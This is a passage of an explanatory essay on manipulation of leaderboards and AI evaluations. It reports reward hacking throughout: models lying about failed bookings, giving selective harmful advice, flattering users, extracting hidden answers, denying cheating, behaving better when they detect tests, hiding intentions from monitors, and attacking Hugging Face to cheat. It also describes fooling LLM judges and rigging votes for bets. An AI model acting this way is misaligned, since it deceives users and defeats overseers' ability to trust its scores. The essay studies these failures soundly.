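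If votes from the testing period stay in the score, fresh votes dilute the error just as honest ratings dilute false ones. A model chosen after 3,000 votes still has 60 percent of its original error after another 2,000, and by then its maker has probably advertised its rank. In 2025 Arena promised to label such a model's score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, if its maker had tested more than ten versions at once. Using only fresh votes would remove the error immediately, but the early scores would be noisier.

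The two sides also disagree about who was allowed to test models privately. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew about private testing. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many versions as its systems can handle.

Arena has since become a large business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that its paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena has a strong reason to remove false votes, because nobody would pay for rankings they didn't trust, but it also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Amazon also has mixed motives, since it needs shoppers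 to trust its reviews but earns money from the sales that fake reviews produce.

Arena no longer ranks models only by which answers people prefer. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes a new alignment ranking, which covers whether models take actions users didn't request and whether they falsely claim to have finished a task.

### Bets on the leaderboard

Some prediction markets pay according to these rankings. A Polymarket contract on which company has the best AI model at the end of 2026 pays out on whichever company is first on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on 31 December, according to the rules that Struct copied in June 2026. If two models have the same rank, their unrounded scores break the tie.

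Someone who can rig votes can therefore bet on a model and then push it into first place, which gives even people who don't care about AI a reason to distort the leaderboard. The contract depends on a single reading at noon, so the model has to stay in first place only until then. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts also depended on a single reading at first. If the second-placed company's contract costs 10 cents, a trader could buy 10,000 of them for $1,000, push the company's model into first place and collect $10,000. People who bet on the leading company have a reason to expose the fraud, but they could also protect their money by rigging votes in the opposite direction.

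How much anyone could make depends on how much others bet. Only 23 traders had bet on Amazon in June, and total trading in that contract was $812. Contracts on the leading companies probably attract much more.

Kalshi's contract on the best coding model settles based on rankings from LiveBench, an automated test whose questions change regularly, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). False votes can't affect the result, though a company could still train its models to do well on such tests. Kalshi ignores revisions to the ranking after the deadline, so a trader would keep the winnings even if LiveBench later found that a score was wrong.

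### Making influence something to earn

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an "influence limiter", which disciplines raters much as profits and losses discipline traders, but with influence instead of money. Suppose a site recommends films to Ann. Each time someone rates a film, the site records how much that rating changed its prediction of what Ann would think. If Ann later rates the film herself, the site treats her rating as the outcome that settles the prediction. The rater gains credit if their rating made the prediction more accurate and loses credit if it made the prediction less accurate.

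To protect against an attacker with *n* false accounts, the site gives each new account a starting credit of *c*/*n* and limits each rating's influence so that no account can lose more credit than it has. Together, the *n* accounts can do at most *c* of damage, after subtracting any help they gave. This bound holds regardless of how many raters are honest.

An attacker can still earn credit with useful ratings and then use it to give a harmful one. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) traces this problem to economic models in which someone profits from building a reputation for being a type of person they aren't. The limiter caps the harm at the earlier help plus the starting credit. But an attacker could give Ann slightly helpful ratings of many films she hardly cares about, then mislead her about one that matters to her.

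The protection also wastes information from honest newcomers, because they start with as little influence as the attacker's accounts. Suppose *c* is 1, a rater needs a credit of 1 to have full influence, and each useful rating increases a rater's credit by half. The starting credit is 0.01 when protecting against 100 false accounts, so an honest rater needs 12 useful ratings to reach full influence, compared with 23 when protecting against 10,000.

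In general, the amount of information the site discards from each honest rater grows in proportion to log(*n*/*c*). Resnick and Sami prove that any method with the same guarantee must discard about this much in the worst case, because it can't at first tell a well-informed newcomer from a random guesser. To protect against an unlimited number of false accounts, a site would have to ignore every rater.

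The limiter would be hard to use on a leaderboard like Arena because nobody later finds out which of two answers was really better, whereas Ann eventually watches the film. Arena could give more influence to voters who agree with the majority, but it would lose information from people with unusual needs, and an attacker with enough accounts could become the majority.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) deals with a harder case, in which people seldom get advice from the same source twice. Its system handles a series of possible interactions, such as sales or favours, each between two of its *N* users. It lets everyone deal with everyone at first, then gradually separates users whose dealings go badly and reconnects those who seem worth trusting.

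Christiano compares the honest users' total gain with what they would have gained if they had known one another from the start and dealt only with one another. After *T* possible interactions, the shortfall is at most a constant multiple of

*ρ*(*NT*²)^(1/3)

where *ρ* is the most that one interaction can help or harm a user. If *k* is *T*/*N*, each dishonest user adds at most about *ρk*^(2/3) to the shortfall. Leaving out the constant, that is 100*ρ* when *k* is 1,000. No system can guarantee much less than *ρk*^(1/2), or about 32*ρ*, because honest users have to deal with strangers to find out which ones are dishonest.

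The guarantee holds for a community of any size with any number of dishonest members, but it can take a long time to ensure any gain. In Christiano's main example, a person who does a favour loses 1, and the recipient gains slightly more than that on average. The benefit is sometimes zero, so nobody can tell a favour that brought no benefit from one that never happened. Suppose the average benefit is 1.5 and the largest is 2. If half of the users are honest and the unknown constant is 1, the honest users are guaranteed a gain only after *k* reaches about 4,000. If a tenth are honest, *k* has to reach 64 million. These are worst cases, and the system might do far better in practice.

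Christiano's system requires verifiable identities, which prevents people from impersonating one another but not from opening many accounts. Each account adds to the possible damage, so both designs work better on a site where accounts are expensive. Expedia's booking rule makes fake reviews expensive without tracking anyone's reputation, but it also excludes honest guests who booked elsewhere.

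## Do evaluation scores correct themselves when the scored system pushes on them?

AI developers often use a model's scores to train it. A false score can therefore change the model in ways that produce more false scores, whereas a fake hotel review doesn't change the hotel.

In a market, people can profit by correcting an error, and the opportunity disappears once the error is gone. Training instead reinforces behaviour that exploits an error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader overrates a shortcut, the model takes it more often, which gives the program more examples to reinforce.

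Suppose the insurance agent does honest work on 99 percent of practice claims and gets full marks on half of those. On the other 1 percent, it takes a shortcut that always gets full marks. If each round of training multiplies the odds of a behaviour in proportion to its average score, the odds of the shortcut double every round. The agent takes the shortcut on 56 percent of claims after seven rounds and on 91 percent after ten.

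The grader can reverse this by giving no marks to the shortcuts it catches, but in this example it must catch more than half of them. If honest work succeeded only one time in ten, the grader would have to catch more than nine in ten. The incentive to take shortcuts is therefore strongest on the tasks that are hardest for the model.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless case of this loop. OpenAI built a grader to reward a "nerdy" personality, and the grader happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained new models on some of those answers, and several models ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

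### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

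In another setting, users asked for advice about problems such as drug use. Most rated the answers sensibly, but a few approved when the model encouraged them to do something harmful. Even when only 2 percent of users approved of such answers, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

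Williams and colleagues tried two corrections. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They then had a second AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying about bookings but began steering users away from booking, which was harder to detect.

In April 2025, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users rather than simulated ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to its GPT-4o model had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

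Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

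This correction took only four days, but it depended on people considering evidence other than the scores that had supported the launch. The fault was also easy to notice. Willison (2025) called it a big story and had already heard from several journalists. Harmful advice that reached only 2 percent of users might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### AI systems as graders

Developers often use AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested three benchmarks that used GPT-4 as the judge by submitting a program that gave the same meaningless answer to every question.

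| Benchmark | Meaningless answer | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (comparisons won, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (comparisons won) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Fixed answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful answers exploited a technical weakness in how the automated judge processed text, and any person reading them would have rejected them. Correcting such an obvious error would be very profitable in a market, but on an automated benchmark the error only makes cheating more worthwhile.

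Later judges have improved but still make mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even state-of-the-art models judged inconsistently, depending on which answers they were comparing. Explicit marking criteria helped, and extra training as a judge usually did too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

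These biases are much smaller than a preference for meaningless text, but training can amplify them. If a judge scores one style of answer 5 percent higher, then under the simple rule from the insurance example, that style would grow from 1 percent of answers to half in about 94 rounds.

### Tests of completed tasks

Even on a coding test, where a program either works or doesn't, a model may be able to pass without doing the job, because the check is usually another program. Researchers call this reward hacking.

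In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer.

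| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look less capable than it is, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly.

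Other tests have found very different rates of cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates ranging from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining rates from different tests, because the rates depend on the tasks and on how much access the model has to the scoring code.

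Comparisons within one test are more informative. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6 percent of the time, while a version trained heavily by reinforcement learning (training on scores) cheated 13.9 percent of the time. This fits the idea that training on scores encourages cheating, but this is only one pair of models. Some models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones, where honest work is less likely to succeed.

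Anthropic found that some of its computer-use training environments had accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing login details, and that the habit had spread to environments the model had not trained on. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future training, which protects later models but does not by itself undo what Mythos 5.1 had learned. Even so, Mythos 5.1 had one of the lowest rates of successful cheating in training among recent models.

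A low rate of cheating can also be misleading if the model knows it is being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. The model's internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

A small experiment suggests a larger effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task's prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent. The result comes from a single artificial task, and the author calls it very tentative.

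METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. We therefore can't tell from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent rate alone whether the model is honest or good at recognising tests.

### Is the model trying to influence its score?

A model manipulates its score, in the sense used for markets, only if it acts in order to change that score. A model that mentions goblins because such answers scored well in training may have picked up the habit without any such aim. Repairing the grader may be enough to stop an accidental habit, but a model that acts to raise its score may look for another flaw.

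A model's written reasoning can be evidence of reward hacking. In Thaman's benchmark, 72 percent of the episodes with reward hacking included an explicit rationale for it. But models can also rationalise bad behaviour. When the models that Williams and colleagues trained gave harmful advice, their reasoning almost always appealed to the user's well-being.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a model's motives by changing what it believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

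| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the late model had broken promises out of habit, its beliefs about the grader should have made little difference. The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. The experiment also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

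Learning to cheat can focus some models on their grader more than others. Højmark and colleagues applied a similar test to two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Both followed the grader's supposed preferences about coding style more than the original models did. The gap between copies with opposite beliefs about those preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for the other.

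Researchers can also close a loophole and see what the model does next. Thaman found that simple changes to the test environment cut the rate of cheating by 88 percent without reducing success on the tasks, which suggests that most of the cheating was opportunistic. Rogero describes more persistent agents, which looked for another source of leaked answers when they lost access to one. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on an evaluation.

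### Who gains from correcting a score?

The quickest check is a fresh test that neither the model nor its developer has seen. Suppose the insurance agent has obtained half the answers to its audit and makes 15 errors on the audit's 1,000 claims. On 1,000 new claims it would make about 30 errors, give or take 5, so a retest would probably reveal within days that the answers had leaked. A retest on 100 claims would be too small, because the expected number of errors would be 3 instead of 1.5, which is too hard to tell apart from chance.

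Buyers gain from an accurate retest. Rival developers gain too, but like a hotel's competitor, they benefit from any fall in the score, whether or not it is accurate. A neutral organisation can instead keep the test questions secret. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to disclose that it had trained the model on public test questions from a reasoning benchmark. It also replaced a chart of public test scores with results that the ARC Foundation had reported from a partly private test set.

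A model can't memorise questions it has never seen, but it may still recognise that it is taking a test. Questions can also leak once people start using them. Rogero cites an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark that found 63 percent of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer. And a developer who repeatedly uses a private test to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick versions that scored well by luck, as companies did on Arena.

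Real outcomes are harder to fake than test results, but they arrive later. Customers would benefit if the insurance company corrected its agent's mistakes, but those mistakes would already have harmed them. The flattery in GPT-4o was obvious within days, whereas an appeal against a refused claim could take months. The agent can also influence which outcomes people see, for instance by discouraging customers from appealing. Similarly, users whom the booking model talked out of travelling had no missing ticket to complain about.

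Independent evaluators can find problems before a release, sometimes ones the developer missed. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. Evaluators earn fees or a reputation for good work, but unlike a trader who corrects a wrong price, they don't automatically earn more for finding a larger error.

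Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and let it read the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but advises the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. When outsiders tested Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's safeguards refused some prompts or sent them to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators then had to decide whether to count refusals as failures.

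The model itself can mislead evaluators by cheating or by deliberately doing badly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes work to improve its automated monitors for both. If METR kept the details of these monitors secret, it would be harder for a developer to train a model to evade them, on purpose or by accident.

A reward for proving a score false is the closest equivalent to the profit a trader makes by correcting a manipulated price. A buyer or regulator could offer it, and someone might claim it within days of publication. Suppose a thorough check costs $2,000 and always finds the fault if there is one. If one score in 20 is false, the reward must exceed $40,000 to make checking worthwhile. If the reward deters cheating until only one score in 100 is false, it must exceed $200,000. A fixed reward will leave some false scores in place, because people stop checking once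 false scores are too rare for the reward to cover the cost.

Rewards also create new ways to cheat. Someone could leak a test's answers to a model's developer and then claim the reward for exposing the leak. If AI systems do the checking, they may learn to persuade the judge instead of finding real errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which examines debates between AI systems before a weaker AI judge, notes that known biases, such as favouring longer answers, also matter when the judge reads a debate.

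A sponsor could instead open a prediction market on the result of a future retest. Anyone who doubted the published score could then bet against it, and buyers could see that doubt in the price before the retest. A wrong score would still stand until then, and the market would need enough traders and a retest that the model couldn't influence.

All of these checks become less reliable if the developer trains on their results. Rogero reports that monitors can catch cheating by reading a model's reasoning, but that when developers made such monitors part of the training reward, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating. To keep a check independent, a developer can use it to find faulty training tasks, as Anthropic did with its computer environments, without rewarding the model for passing it.
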